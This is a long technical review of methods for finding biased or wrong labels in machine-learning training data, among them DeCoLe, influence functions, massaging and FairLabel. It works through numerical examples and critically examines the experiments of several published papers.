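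Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, explain that the full method also estimates how many labels are wrong. Suppose that of 1,000 records with positive labels, 600 reach the positive threshold and 200 fall to the negative one. The method ignores the 200 in between and scales the other 800 up to 1,000, which gives an estimate of 250 wrong labels. The analyst can then retrain after deleting either the flagged records or the estimated number of errors, starting with the least plausible labels.

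### One threshold for two groups

Sharing thresholds between groups can cause the method to miss errors in a group with many flips. The three kinds of people in the census section have true chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of being qualified. If α in group A rises to 30% and the model can tell the groups apart, the people most likely to be qualified score 0.63 in A and 0.9 in B. The positive threshold over both groups is 0.67, so the method flags none of A's flipped labels. A threshold calculated from A's records alone would be 0.49, and the people at 0.63 would score above it. When β is zero, flips multiply every score in A and A's own threshold by 1 − α, so the same people score above the threshold however high α is.

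If the model cannot distinguish between the groups, equally qualified people in A and B get the same score. In this example, one model then flags the same labels as two separate models would.

A single model can also fail because the same features mean different things in different groups. Li and colleagues give the example of hate speech, which often uses coded slurs or moral condemnation against sexual minorities, and old stereotypes or dehumanising language against racial groups. A model trained mostly on one kind may give the other a low probability of being hate speech. Its predictions then make correct hate speech labels look wrong and hide cases where the label is missing.

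### Decoupled confident learning

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) proposed DeCoLe, a method that trains one model per group and calculates each group's thresholds from that group's own records. It runs the procedure above on each group, then pools the flagged records into one list. It requires each person's group membership but no trusted sample.

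Here are ten invented records, with probabilities from each group's own model:

| Record | Group | Observed label | p̂ | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 7 | B | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 8 | B | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 9 | B | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | B | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

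In group A, the positive threshold is (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60 and the negative threshold is (0.65 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.30. Record 3 has a negative label, but its p̂ of 0.65 is above the positive threshold, so DeCoLe flags it. In group B, the thresholds are (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.75 and (0.50 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.40. Record 8 has a positive label, but its p̂ of 0.35 is below the negative threshold, so DeCoLe also flags it. It flags no other records, and both flags are correct.

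With the same probabilities, a shared pair of thresholds for all ten records would be 0.69 and 0.34. Records 3 and 8 would both narrowly miss being flagged.

The arithmetic does not use the true labels, so DeCoLe would still flag record 8 if it belonged to a qualified person with an unusual history.

### What the theorems assume

Li and colleagues prove that, given enough data, DeCoLe identifies the wrong labels exactly under two conditions. First, α and β must be below 0.5 in every group. Second, every truly positive record in a group must have a predicted probability of exactly 1 − α, and every truly negative one exactly β. In group A of the example population, all 400 qualified people would need a predicted probability of 0.75, and all 600 unqualified people would need zero.

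Each threshold is a weighted average of 1 − α and β, so the positive threshold cannot be higher than 1 − α. Every qualified person with a flipped label therefore scores at or above it. The published proof shows only that DeCoLe flags all the wrong labels, but it also follows from the same averages that DeCoLe flags no correct ones. With exact scores, α + β below 1 would be enough.

The condition on the scores is much harder to meet than the one on the flips. For a group's scores to take only two values, the features must completely determine the true label, which they almost never do in practice.

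A second theorem allows error in each record's score, as long as it is smaller than the distance between the ideal score and the threshold, a distance that can be tiny. If half of a group is truly positive, α is 40% and β is 5%, the ideal score for true positives is 0.60 and the positive threshold is about 0.56, so the error must be smaller than about 0.04. When β is zero, as in group A, the ideal score equals the threshold, so the theorem allows no error except one that shifts every score in the group by the same amount.

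### The synthetic test

The main synthetic dataset has 10,000 records, two features and two groups. The minority makes up 30% of the records and has a flip rate α of 40%, as if employers had often turned away its qualified applicants. The majority has a flip rate β of 20%. All other flip rates are 5%.

The data is designed so that the first feature best separates true positives from true negatives in the minority, while the second best separates them in the majority. The minority's true positives cluster around (7, 4), very close to the majority's true negatives around (6, 3). The majority's true positives cluster around (5, 7). A straight-line classifier fitted to everyone mostly learns the majority's pattern, so it tends to treat qualified members of the minority as unqualified.

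The researchers compared DeCoLe with confident learning, random selection and co-teaching. In co-teaching, two models train side by side, and each picks the records that best fit its own predictions for the other to learn from. The researchers treated the records left out as flagged. All the methods used logistic regression.

DeCoLe had the highest detection recall in both groups, and its largest lead was in the minority. Li and colleagues give exact figures for several variations, including these two:

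| Detection recall | 30% minority, α = 30% | 70% majority, β = 20% | Half of records, α = 40% | Half of records, β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoLe | 69% | 70% | 69% | 71% |
| Confident learning | 34% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Co-teaching | 34% | 57% | 33% | 62% |
| Random selection | 9% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Confident learning did even worse on the errors that mattered most, which were qualified minority members recorded as unqualified. In the version with the 30% minority, it found 24% of these errors, while DeCoLe found 66%.

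The earlier experiments by Li and colleagues in 2023 also measured detection precision, and DeCoLe did better there too. Confident learning had very low precision on the minority's positive labels because it flagged many that were correct. Deleting the records it flagged made the label bias worse, leaving a larger share of the minority's true positives with negative labels than deleting records at random did.

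DeCoLe found about 70% of the flipped labels, even though these flips depend only on group and class, as the theorems require. It probably missed the other 30% because the margin is narrow. A logistic regression gives higher scores to records further from its dividing line, and that variation alone is enough to push many true positives below a threshold 4 points away.

Much of DeCoLe's lead comes from the design of the data. A single logistic regression cannot learn two nearly perpendicular dividing lines, even with each record's group as an input. A more flexible model could, but the experiment doesn't include one. It also doesn't test separate models with shared thresholds, so it doesn't show how much each half of the method contributes.

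### The hate speech test

To test on real errors, Li and colleagues used a set of social media posts that Kennedy and colleagues published in 2020. Each post has two labels. The observed label comes from a single survey question about whether the post is hate speech. The label treated as true combines ratings on eight dimensions, such as whether the post humiliates people or incites violence, after inconsistent raters were removed. Annotators also recorded whom each post targets, and this defines the groups.

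The most concerning error is labeling hate speech as harmless (an α error). Earlier research had found that posts attacking LGBTQ people were particularly at risk of this error.

Li and colleagues ran three tests in 2025, dividing the posts by the target's sexuality (four groups), race (three) or gender (two). They turned each post into 768 numbers with DistilBERT, a small language model, and used neural networks instead of logistic regression. They repeated each test five times. DeCoLe ranked first among the four methods for eight of the nine groups, both in detection recall and in the share of unflagged labels that were right. It ranked second on both measures for posts targeting men. For hate speech recorded as harmless, it had the highest recall for every group, including men.

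Neither measure penalises a method for flagging correct labels. Flagging more records tends to raise both recall and the share of correct labels among the records that remain. The 2025 results therefore do not show how much time reviewers would waste checking correct labels that DeCoLe flags.

The 2023 test covers this on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues used random forests on posts targeting young adults and posts targeting seniors, and compared DeCoLe with confident learning and random selection. DeCoLe had clearly higher recall than both, and its precision was about the same as confident learning's. In both groups, deleting the posts DeCoLe flagged also reduced the share of hate speech recorded as harmless more than deleting those flagged by confident learning. DeCoLe therefore seems to find more wrong labels in real text without a higher proportion of false alarms. It did not improve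 precision as it had on the synthetic data, perhaps because hateful posts about the young and the old differ less than the synthetic groups do.

The second label is a better measure of hate speech, but it is still based on people's ratings, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The findings also come from only one dataset.

### Low confidence without a wrong label

Zhang and colleagues object to a basic assumption of confident learning, that a label with a low predicted probability is probably wrong. A model may give low probabilities to correct labels in an underrepresented group because it was trained on few similar records. Deleting these records would make the group even scarcer and remove the examples most needed for training.

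Their remedy also starts with a separate model for each group, but both models then score the whole dataset. The researchers reason that a fair label should look plausible to a model trained on either group. They also lower the thresholds, first by replacing each score in the average with

log(1 + p̂ + p̂²/2)

This shrinks high scores more than low ones, so very confident predictions raise the threshold less. For example, a score of 0.9 counts as 0.84, and 0.1 still counts as 0.10. The method then subtracts a further margin, removes every record that either model marks as mislabelled, and trains a final model on the rest.

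It is unclear whether lower thresholds protect underrepresented groups. They do if a record stays in the data only when it reaches the threshold for its own label, which is how the text describes the problem. But confident learning flags a record when it reaches the threshold for the opposite label, so lowering that threshold flags more records. The published algorithm seems to work in this second way.

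Zhang and colleagues flipped labels in four real datasets and measured the final model's error rate and equal opportunity gap. The table shows the results for three of the datasets when 40% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were flipped to negative. Reweighting, an earlier method by Jiang and Nachum, changes how much each record counts in training.

| | Adult, error | Adult, gap | COMPAS, error | COMPAS, gap | Law school, error | Law school, gap |
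|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 21.5% | 16 points | 32.1% | 19 points | 22.3% | 31 points |
| Reweighting | 17.5% | 10 points | 41.2% | 4 points | 9.4% | 1 point |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17.5% | 9 points | 30.1% | 16 points | 9.2% | 8 points |

The paper's method beat ordinary confident learning on every measure here, which supports using group information. The paper also claims that its method consistently had the lowest fairness gaps, but reweighting had much smaller ones on COMPAS and the law school data. On COMPAS, reweighting had an error rate of 41%, so its small gap may be another case of a model that serves both groups badly. That does not explain its smaller gap on the law school data, where the error rates were nearly equal.

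The evidence for the objection is weaker. On synthetic data with 40% of labels flipped to favour or disfavour each group, the final model's error was 0.9% with the lowered thresholds and 3.6% with plain averages. The experiments did not measure how many correct labels each method removed from the smaller group, so they do not show how often low confidence wrongly marks a label as an error.

Scoring everyone with both models also risks removing many correct labels. In Li and colleagues' synthetic data, the majority's model would give most of the minority's true positives very low scores, and a record is removed if either model flags it.

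### Correct labels flagged and wrong labels missed

DeCoLe flags labels even when none are wrong. Its thresholds are averages, so some correct labels will fall on the wrong side of them unless the features fully determine every label. Among the 1,000 people whose true chances of being qualified are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.2 when no labels are flipped. DeCoLe then flags 80 correct labels, those of the 25 unqualified people at 0.9 and the 55 qualified people at 0.1.

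The whole example population, with α at 25% in group A, gives these results:

| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (4,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative labels flagged | 81, of which 56 are wrong | 100, none wrong |
| Positive labels flagged | 41, none wrong | 220, none wrong |

Recall is 56% and precision is 13%. This precision is far better than choosing at random would give, since only 2% of all labels are wrong, and high precision is hard to achieve when errors are so rare. But most flagged labels are correct, so deleting them automatically is a poor idea. The flags are more useful for comparing groups. DeCoLe flags 8.1% of people in A for a suspicious negative label, compared with 2.5% in B. If the groups are otherwise alike, this correctly suggests that people in A were unfairly rejected.

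Small groups make the predictions less reliable. If group A had 100 people instead of 1,000, only 20 of them would have a true chance of 0.6. Their observed chance is 0.45, but an estimate from 20 people has a standard error of about 11 points, and the positive threshold is only 7.5 points higher. Random variation would largely determine whether DeCoLe flagged their negative labels. Li and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 3,000 posts for a similar reason, so their results do not cover small groups. Combining small groups would give the model more data but bring back the problem of mixed patterns.

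A group's own model can also learn the bias. Suppose again that all 100 wrong labels belong to members of group A who live in one district, and that the model's inputs include where people live. Everyone from A in that district has a negative label, so A's model scores them all near zero and their labels look right. DeCoLe flags none of the 100 wrong labels, but it flags about 60 correct labels elsewhere in the group.

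The separate models cause the problem here. If four-fifths of the district's residents belong to B and have correct labels, a single model given the district but not the group would score its most qualified residents at 0.72. The shared positive threshold would be 0.67, and the method would find 56 of the 100 errors. Scoring A's records with B's model, as Zhang and colleagues do, should also find them. Separate models work best when the features mean different things in each group, and shared models work best when the labelling errors follow a feature within a group, but an analyst rarely knows which is true.

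Li and colleagues acknowledge that DeCoLe's theory does not cover label errors that depend on other features. They point out that errors in hate speech labels probably do depend on such features to some extent, and that DeCoLe still beat the alternatives on hate speech data.

The label errors that DeCoLe finds may not be the ones that cause the model's mistakes. With random flips in group A, all 56 of the wrong labels it finds belong to people with a true chance of 0.9, whom a model trained on the biased data would accept anyway. The model wrongly rejects the people at 0.6, whose 30 flipped labels DeCoLe misses because their scores are too close to the middle. Correcting all 56 labels and retraining would leave group A's true positive rate unchanged at 56%. Influence scores are meant to find the harmful labels directly, by estimating how much each training label contributes to a model's errors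 or fairness gap.

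## Tracing a fairness gap back to individual training labels

The most direct way to learn how one training label affects a model is to change it, retrain the model and compare the results. This is slow because each label tested needs its own retraining. In an experiment in *Label Flipping for Group Fairness* (Thandri and Pradhan, 2025), choosing the next label to flip in the COMPAS data took 576 seconds with retraining and 2.4 seconds with an estimate based on influence functions.

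Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training record counted for slightly more, without retraining the model. They come from robust statistics, where statisticians use them to identify outliers. Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017.

### How one record affects a fairness metric

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. In logistic regression these are the weights on the features. Write θ for the parameters, zᵢ for training record i with its label, and M for the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test record or a fairness gap. Giving record i a little more weight in training changes M at a rate of

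−∇M(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

The factors are easiest to read from right to left:

- **∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ)** is the gradient of the loss on record i, a list of how fast the penalty for that record rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. A record that the model already fits well has a small gradient and exerts little pull.
- **H⁻¹** is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Where it curves sharply, the other records hold the parameters in place. Where it is nearly flat, the same pull moves them a long way.
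- **∇M(θ)** lists how fast M changes as each parameter increases.

The product combines how strongly the training record pulls on the parameters, how far the parameters move in response, and how that movement changes M. Koh and Liang used the loss on a test record as M. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) uses a group's fairness metric instead.

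To estimate the effect of flipping a label, an analyst compares the record's pull with the new label to its pull with the old one. With n training records, the change in M is about

−(1/n) × ∇M(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × [∇ℓ(xᵢ, 1 − ỹᵢ) − ∇ℓ(xᵢ, ỹᵢ)]

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. A logistic regression with 50 weights needs only 2,500 entries. ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, would need about 120 trillion, so researchers have to approximate the Hessian for networks like this.

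Fairness metrics need an approximation too. A true positive rate counts yes-or-no decisions, so a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged, and its gradient is zero. Adebayo and colleagues therefore replace each decision with the predicted probability. Yao and Liu (2023) make a similar substitution in *On the Cause of Unfairness*.

### Influence in the example population

This substitution affects which labels come first. Suppose that α is 25% in group A, as before, and that the model scores each kind of person in each group separately. Each score is then the share of those people recorded as qualified. Changing one negative label to positive among the 250 people with a true chance of 0.9 of being qualified raises the score of all 250 by 0.4 percentage points. The last column below shows how much one such change raises the average score of A's truly qualified people.

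| True chance p | Negative labels in A | Of which wrong | Effect of changing one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 | 56 | 0.225 points |
| 0.6 | 110 | 30 | 0.150 points |
| 0.1 | 509 | 14 | 0.025 points |

Ranking by influence puts the people at 0.9 first. About 69% of their negative labels are wrong, so a reviewer who started there would find the same 56 errors as DeCoLe, with fewer false alarms. As before, correcting them would not change any decisions.

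The labels in the middle row matter most for decisions. Correcting only 11 of the row's 30 wrong labels would raise its observed chance from 0.45 to just over 0.5. The model would then accept all 200 people in the row, and A's true positive rate would rise from 56% to 86%. The influence score does not capture this jump because it measures average scores.

### Random errors and small groups

Before ranking any labels, Adebayo and colleagues measured how much label errors change fairness metrics. They used census data on income, employment and public health insurance, a bank's credit records, and online comments labelled as toxic or not. Their models were logistic regression, boosted trees and, for the comments, a ResNet-18.

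Their main measure was expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted predictions into ten bins by the model's confidence, found the difference in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averaged these differences, weighted by bin size. They did this separately for the largest and smallest demographic groups in each dataset. They flipped labels uniformly at random, so the tests cover random noise, not label bias.

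In one experiment, they kept the model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels. On the census income data, flipping 10% changed the calibration error by at least 20%. In the other experiment, they left the test labels unchanged and flipped training labels. Flipping even 5% of them significantly changed the metrics for minority groups. On average, the percentage change in calibration error was 1.5 times as large for the minority group as for the majority.

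It is unclear how much of this comes from group size. If a share a of the predictions in a bin is correct, flipping a share e of the test labels at random changes the measured share to

a − e × (2a − 1)

Flipping 10% of labels makes a bin that is 90% correct appear 82% correct, whatever the group's size, though chance moves the result more in a small group. The same absolute rise in calibration error is also a larger percentage change for a group that starts with a low error, so the figure of 1.5 does not mean that minorities' calibration worsened by 1.5 times as many points.

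For training labels, group size is a more natural explanation. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a small group may have too few correctly labelled examples left for the model to learn its patterns. They found some support for this in a separate experiment on CIFAR-10 pictures, which they split into two artificial groups by inverting some of them, with 30% in the minority. They then trained networks with three methods designed to tolerate label errors. The majority's calibration was stable until more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, while the minority's was sensitive even to low error rates.

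### Checking the top 50 records

The ranking test measures how well influence can be used to find label errors. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels at random, trained a logistic regression and ranked the records in several ways. They then calculated the fraction of the top 50 records that had flipped labels, which is the detection precision for a reviewer with time to check 50 records.

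| Ranking | Census | Credit | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the record's label on calibration | 71% | 69% | 82% |
| Influence of the record's weight on calibration | 47% | 51% | 45% |
| Training loss | 11% | 21% | 15% |

A reviewer using label influence would find between 35 and 41 wrong labels, compared with 5 to 15 when picking records at random. Ranking by training loss was no better than chance, and confident learning was little better, at 15% to 25% on the census and credit tasks.

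The failure of training loss is surprising, because a model should fit wrong labels badly. Memorisation can hardly explain the result, though Adebayo and colleagues suggest it does. They suggest that modern models memorise their training data, including the errors, and so have a low loss on wrong labels. Large networks do this, but a logistic regression with at most 50 features cannot memorise the labels of more than 100,000 people. Confident learning, which guards against memorisation, also did badly.

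Training loss should help find wrong labels when the model is well fitted. If 20% of all labels are flipped, then among people with a true 0.95 chance of a positive label, 83% of those with a negative label have it because of a flip. One possible reason for the poor result is that the 50 highest losses in a huge dataset belong to very unusual people. A simple model can be confidently wrong about them even though their labels are correct.

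The success of label influence is also hard to explain from the published formula, which replaces the bracket in the flipping formula with the rate at which the record's gradient changes as its label increases. For logistic regression with labels of 0 and 1, this rate is minus the record's features, whatever the label is. Two people with identical features would therefore get the same score even if only one was labelled correctly, so the score could not find random flips better than chance. The experiments must have used the label in some way that the formula leaves out, and coding the labels as −1 and +1 would be enough to do this.

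### Relabelling and fine-tuning

Adebayo and colleagues also tried correcting labels automatically. They flipped 20% of the training labels and ranked the records by how much each label influenced calibration. They then reversed the labels of the top 20% and trained the model for one more pass through the data. Calibration improved for every group, with the largest improvement in the smallest group.

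The labels themselves may not have improved as much. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the method reverses 2,000. If 71% of the reversed labels were wrong, 580 wrong labels remain and the method adds 580 more, for a total of 1,160. If only half were wrong, the dataset has as many wrong labels as before. The 71% figure comes from the top 50 records, and precision is normally lower further down a ranking. The paper does not report precision for the top 20%, which is tens of thousands of records in the larger datasets.

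The paper also offers a proof that relabelling cannot make a group's calibration worse. It starts from a known limit,

calibration error ≤ 2 × √((loss − lowest possible loss) / κ)

where κ measures how strongly the loss function curves. Relabelling lowers the loss on the test set, according to an earlier theorem, and so lowers the limit. But a lower limit does not guarantee a lower error. If the limit fell from 0.10 to 0.08, the calibration error could still rise from 0.03 to 0.06. The evidence for the method is therefore the experiment, and the theorem adds little to it.

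### Group-dependent flips in the census data

Experiments with randomly flipped labels do not show whether influence estimates can find label bias. Yao and Liu tested this on the Adult dataset, using a logistic regression model that did not have sex as a feature. Their method, Concept Influence for Fairness, estimates how a fairness gap would change if a training record had a different label, group or feature value. For labels, it uses the flipping formula above.

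They gave men and women very different flip rates. For one sex α was 15% and β was 45%, while for the other α was 55% and β was 35%. The effect on the trained model was large:

| Gap | Original labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 16.1% | 49.6% |
| Equal opportunity | 31.4% | 77.3% |
| Equalized odds (average of the two absolute gaps) | 19.1% | 63.3% |

The decision-bar formula from the census section helps explain why. The first pair of rates lowers the bar from 0.5 to 0.125, while the second raises it to 1.5, which nobody can reach. A model that could infer sex from the other features would accept many unqualified people of one sex and reject everyone of the other.

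Yao and Liu then flagged the labels whose reversal would most reduce the gap. They plot the detection precision without giving a number, and describe it as high compared with flagging the same share of records at random. Reversing the flagged labels and retraining made the model fairer.

Random flagging is an easy baseline to beat here. Given the shares of men and women in Adult who earn over $50,000, between 36% and 41% of all training labels were wrong, depending on which sex had which error rates, so random flagging would have about that precision. Someone who knew only each person's sex and label could do better. In the group where β was 45%, more than half of the recorded positives were wrong, so picking among them at random would give a precision above 50%. The test shows that influence can find the part of the data where wrong labels are concentrated, but it is weaker evidence that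 influence can pick out the wrong labels within that part.

A check on COMPAS supports the influence estimates. Yao and Liu removed the 100 training records with the highest estimated influence on the demographic parity gap, retrained the model and measured how the gap changed. They then did the same for the next 100, and so on. Plotted against each other, the estimated and actual changes lay roughly along a straight line.

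### Handwritten digits and chest X-rays

Logistic regression is the easiest case for influence functions. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) applied them to neural networks, starting with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used only the fours and nines, about 11,800 training images, relabelled 20% of the nines as fours and trained a small network.

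Each training image's score is its average influence on the loss across all the test images that the network misclassified. A positive score means that giving the image more weight would increase that average loss. To keep the Hessian manageable, the calculation uses only its diagonal, which treats each parameter as if it moved independently of the others.

With a cutoff of 0.5, the method flagged almost 90% of the flipped images and 0.4% of the others, or about 1,070 wrong labels and 42 correct ones, a precision of around 96%. The researchers could see where a good cutoff lay because they knew which labels they had flipped, but a user would have to guess. They also did not compare influence with a simpler method such as confident learning, which might have found most of the same flips because fours and nines are easy to tell apart.

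The results on CheXpert were much weaker. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative and trained a ResNet-18. Flipped labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels scored high too. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this significant because only 20% of the training labels were flipped. At that rate, however, three or more out of ten would occur by chance about a third of the time. The true rate was lower because they flipped only positive labels. If half the scans were positive, the probability would be about 7%, so a single scan would still be weak evidence.

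The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned the X-rays well enough, and that their Hessian, which covered only the network's last layer, may have been too crude. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be real label errors, since CheXpert's original labels were unreliable.

Both experiments test class-dependent errors, not label bias between demographic groups as the paper's title suggests. The researchers treat the nines as the affected subgroup, but the nines are a class. In CheXpert, α was 20% for every patient with the condition, whatever their sex, age or race. The calculation also uses no fairness metric. A test of label bias would flip positive labels in only one demographic group and check whether the scores can be used to find those flips without flagging correct labels in the other group.

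### The need for clean test labels

All these experiments changed the training labels but not the test labels. Influence relies on unaltered test labels more than many detection methods do, because M is usually calculated from them. If the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, there may be no measured gap to trace.

In the example population, a model trained on the biased labels gives A's three kinds of people scores of 0.675, 0.45 and 0.075. If the test labels have the same flips, these scores exactly match the share of each kind labeled positive, so the calibration error is zero. Measured against the true labels, the error is 10 points. An analyst who had only the recorded labels would see perfect calibration and have no reason to rank the training labels.

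A small set of verified labels may be enough to find the training labels responsible. Zhang, Zhu and Wright, in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, look for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make a model predict the verified labels correctly. The verified set can be too small to train a model on, but measuring a fairness gap requires enough people from each group, and the set may include few from a minority group.

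Training records can also be ranked without test labels. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranks them by self-influence, which is how much extra weight on a record would reduce the loss on that same record. Wrong labels often score high because the model has to adjust more to fit them. The paper tested this on data with 10% of the labels flipped at random. Because self-influence measures how unusual a label is rather than whether it harms one group, it could also flag correct labels in a group with few records.

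Group membership is a smaller obstacle because the formula requires it only for the records used to calculate M, whereas DeCoLe requires it for every training record. An organisation could therefore ask a few thousand volunteers for their race or sex, calculate M from their records, and rank the records in a training set that includes neither attribute. If M measures demographic parity, the organisation would not need the volunteers' true labels.

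### Unreliable estimates in large networks

The formula's derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Logistic regression can satisfy both assumptions, but a neural network generally does not. Jørgensen and colleagues cite Basu and colleagues, who found that influence estimates can become inaccurate as networks grow. Newer approximations of the Hessian are faster and preserve more accuracy, and researchers have applied one to large language models.

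Adebayo and colleagues avoided the problem by using only logistic regression for their influence experiments. For the toxic comments, they also compressed each text from 768 numbers to 50 to keep the Hessian small. Their results therefore give little evidence about whether influence would find wrong labels in a large network's training data.

Influence scores also estimate the effect of one small change at a time, but reversing thousands of labels is a large change, and each correction alters the effect of the next. Yao and Liu's check on COMPAS suggests that adding up the estimates works for batches of 100 records in a logistic regression. For larger corrections, one safeguard is to reverse a small batch, retrain and recalculate the scores before reversing the next.

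### Harmful labels and wrong labels

Even an exact influence score measures whether changing a label would narrow a gap, not whether the label is wrong. In the example population, the first 191 labels in the ranking are the negative labels of A's people at 0.9 and 0.6, and 86 of them are wrong. The next 1,380 are positive labels in group B, and all of them are correct. They rank high because changing them to negative would lower B's scores and narrow the gap.

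Yao and Liu point out that correcting a wrong label in the advantaged group can instead widen the gap, so an influence ranking puts such errors near the bottom. If some of B's qualified people were also wrongly labeled negative, a reviewer working from the top of the list would never reach them. Finding all the errors, not only those that widen the gap, requires another method alongside influence.

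The distinction matters more if a program changes the labels itself than if a person checks each flagged label first, as Adebayo and colleagues mainly intend. *IFFair* (2025) leaves the labels unchanged and instead weights each training record by its total influence on everyone in a group. Thandri and Pradhan do change labels. On most of their datasets, reversing fewer than 5% of the labels, starting with the most influential, removed the demographic parity gap. They call these labels potentially wrong, but they ranked them only by their effect on the gap, and they acknowledge that the changes may not make the model more accurate.

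## Changing labels to equalise group outcomes

Unlike influence scores, which start from a gap in a model's predictions, an older approach starts from the labels. It compares the share of positive labels in each group, then changes labels until the two shares roughly match. In the example population, 30% of group A and 40% of group B have positive labels, so the gap to close is 10 percentage points.

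### Massaging

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call their version massaging. It changes labels in pairs, giving a positive label to someone in the disadvantaged group and taking one from someone in the advantaged group. The total number of positives stays the same, which suits a bank with a fixed number of loans to give. With n_A and n_B for the group sizes, the number of pairs is

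gap × n_A × n_B / (n_A + n_B)

Massaging uses scores from a model trained on the recorded labels to choose which labels to change. It changes the highest-scoring negatives in the disadvantaged group to positives, and the lowest-scoring positives in the advantaged group to negatives. Kamiran and Calders illustrate this with ten job applicants. Employers accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. Changing one label in each group closes the gap. The rejected woman with the highest score (40%) becomes a positive and the accepted man with the lowest (69%) becomes a negative, which leaves three positives in each group.

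Massaging needs to change 80 pairs of labels in the example population. In A, the 80 highest-scoring negatives are all people with a true chance of 0.9, and about 55 of their labels are wrong. In B, the 80 lowest-scoring positives are people with a true chance of 0.1, and all of their labels are correct. Massaging therefore corrects about 55 errors and adds about 105.

Kamiran and Calders injected no errors, so their experiments cannot show how many wrong labels massaging corrects. They scored their models on the recorded labels, arguing that any alternative would mean assuming which labels were wrong. They give exact figures for a related method, preferential sampling, which duplicates and deletes records near the decision boundary instead of relabelling them. On the Adult dataset, it cut a decision tree's demographic parity gap from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to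 84.3%. In their charts, massaging performs about as well.

That loss does not necessarily mean the model became worse, because the test labels may be biased too. Massaging changes 160 of the 5,000 labels in the example population, so a model that copied the new labels would lose 3.2 percentage points of accuracy when measured against the old ones. If all 80 changes in A happened to correct wrong labels, the model's accuracy on the true labels would not change.

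### Situation testing and FairLabel

Situation testing checks whether a person's outcome would have been different if they had belonged to another group but were otherwise the same. The fictitious job applications described earlier tested this on real employers. In an existing dataset, a model has to take the employer's place. The analyst switches the group in a person's record and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, list this check as causal fairness. They warn that it ignores links between the group and other features. If the model can infer a woman's sex from her occupation, changing only the entry for sex may not change her prediction.

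In the example population, the model gives people in A with a true chance of 0.6 a score of 0.45 and rejects them. If their group is switched to B, it gives them 0.6 and accepts them. Situation testing therefore flags their 110 negative labels, of which 30 are wrong. It misses the 56 wrong labels among people with a true chance of 0.9, because the model accepts them in either group. Because the test detects unequal treatment but doesn't show which group was treated wrongly, it also flags 480 correct positive labels in B, which belong to people the model would reject if they were in A.

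*FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) assumes an answer to that question. Its method trains a model on the advantaged group alone, applies it to the disadvantaged group, and changes negative labels to positive wherever the model predicts positive. An optional second pass trains a model on the disadvantaged group and changes positive labels in the advantaged group to negative wherever that model predicts negative.

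Sengamedu and Pham tested FairLabel on three kinds of synthetic data, with 20% of the disadvantaged group's labels flipped in a known direction. The baseline was a single model trained on all groups together. They describe FairLabel's corrections as right 86.7% of the time, against 71.9% for the baseline. That wording suggests precision, but they define the measure as a true positive rate, which would make it recall. If so, FairLabel found about 87% of the flipped labels.

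FairLabel also made more wrong changes than the baseline, apparently 20% against 11%, although the published definition of these figures is unclear. If 20% is the share of correct negative labels that FairLabel flipped, and half the group is truly positive, then for every 100 people FairLabel would correct 8.7 wrong labels and flip 10 correct ones. Sengamedu and Pham report F1 scores of 0.88 for FairLabel and 0.78 for the baseline, but not accuracy.

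On real data with no injected errors, Sengamedu and Pham report only the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions divided by the advantaged group's. This ratio rose from 0.31 to 0.67 on Adult and from 0.62 to 1.16 on COMPAS, where the disadvantaged group ended up with the higher rate. The example population shows how this can happen. B's model would accept everyone in A at 0.9 and 0.6, so FairLabel would turn all 191 of their negative labels positive and raise A's share of positives to 49%. Sengamedu and Pham suggest tuning the model's threshold to bring the ratio close to 1.

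### Fair-OBNC and GFLC

Fair-OBNC adds a fairness rule to ordering-based noise correction (OBNC), an existing method for finding label errors. OBNC trains many classifiers on the recorded labels and treats a label as suspicious if most of them predict a different one. The larger the majority, the more suspicious the label, and OBNC flips the most suspicious ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues withhold group membership from the classifiers and allow a flip only if it moves a group's share of positive labels towards the overall share. Flipping stops when every group's share is within a tolerance, when the remaining labels are not suspicious enough, or when it reaches a maximum number of flips.

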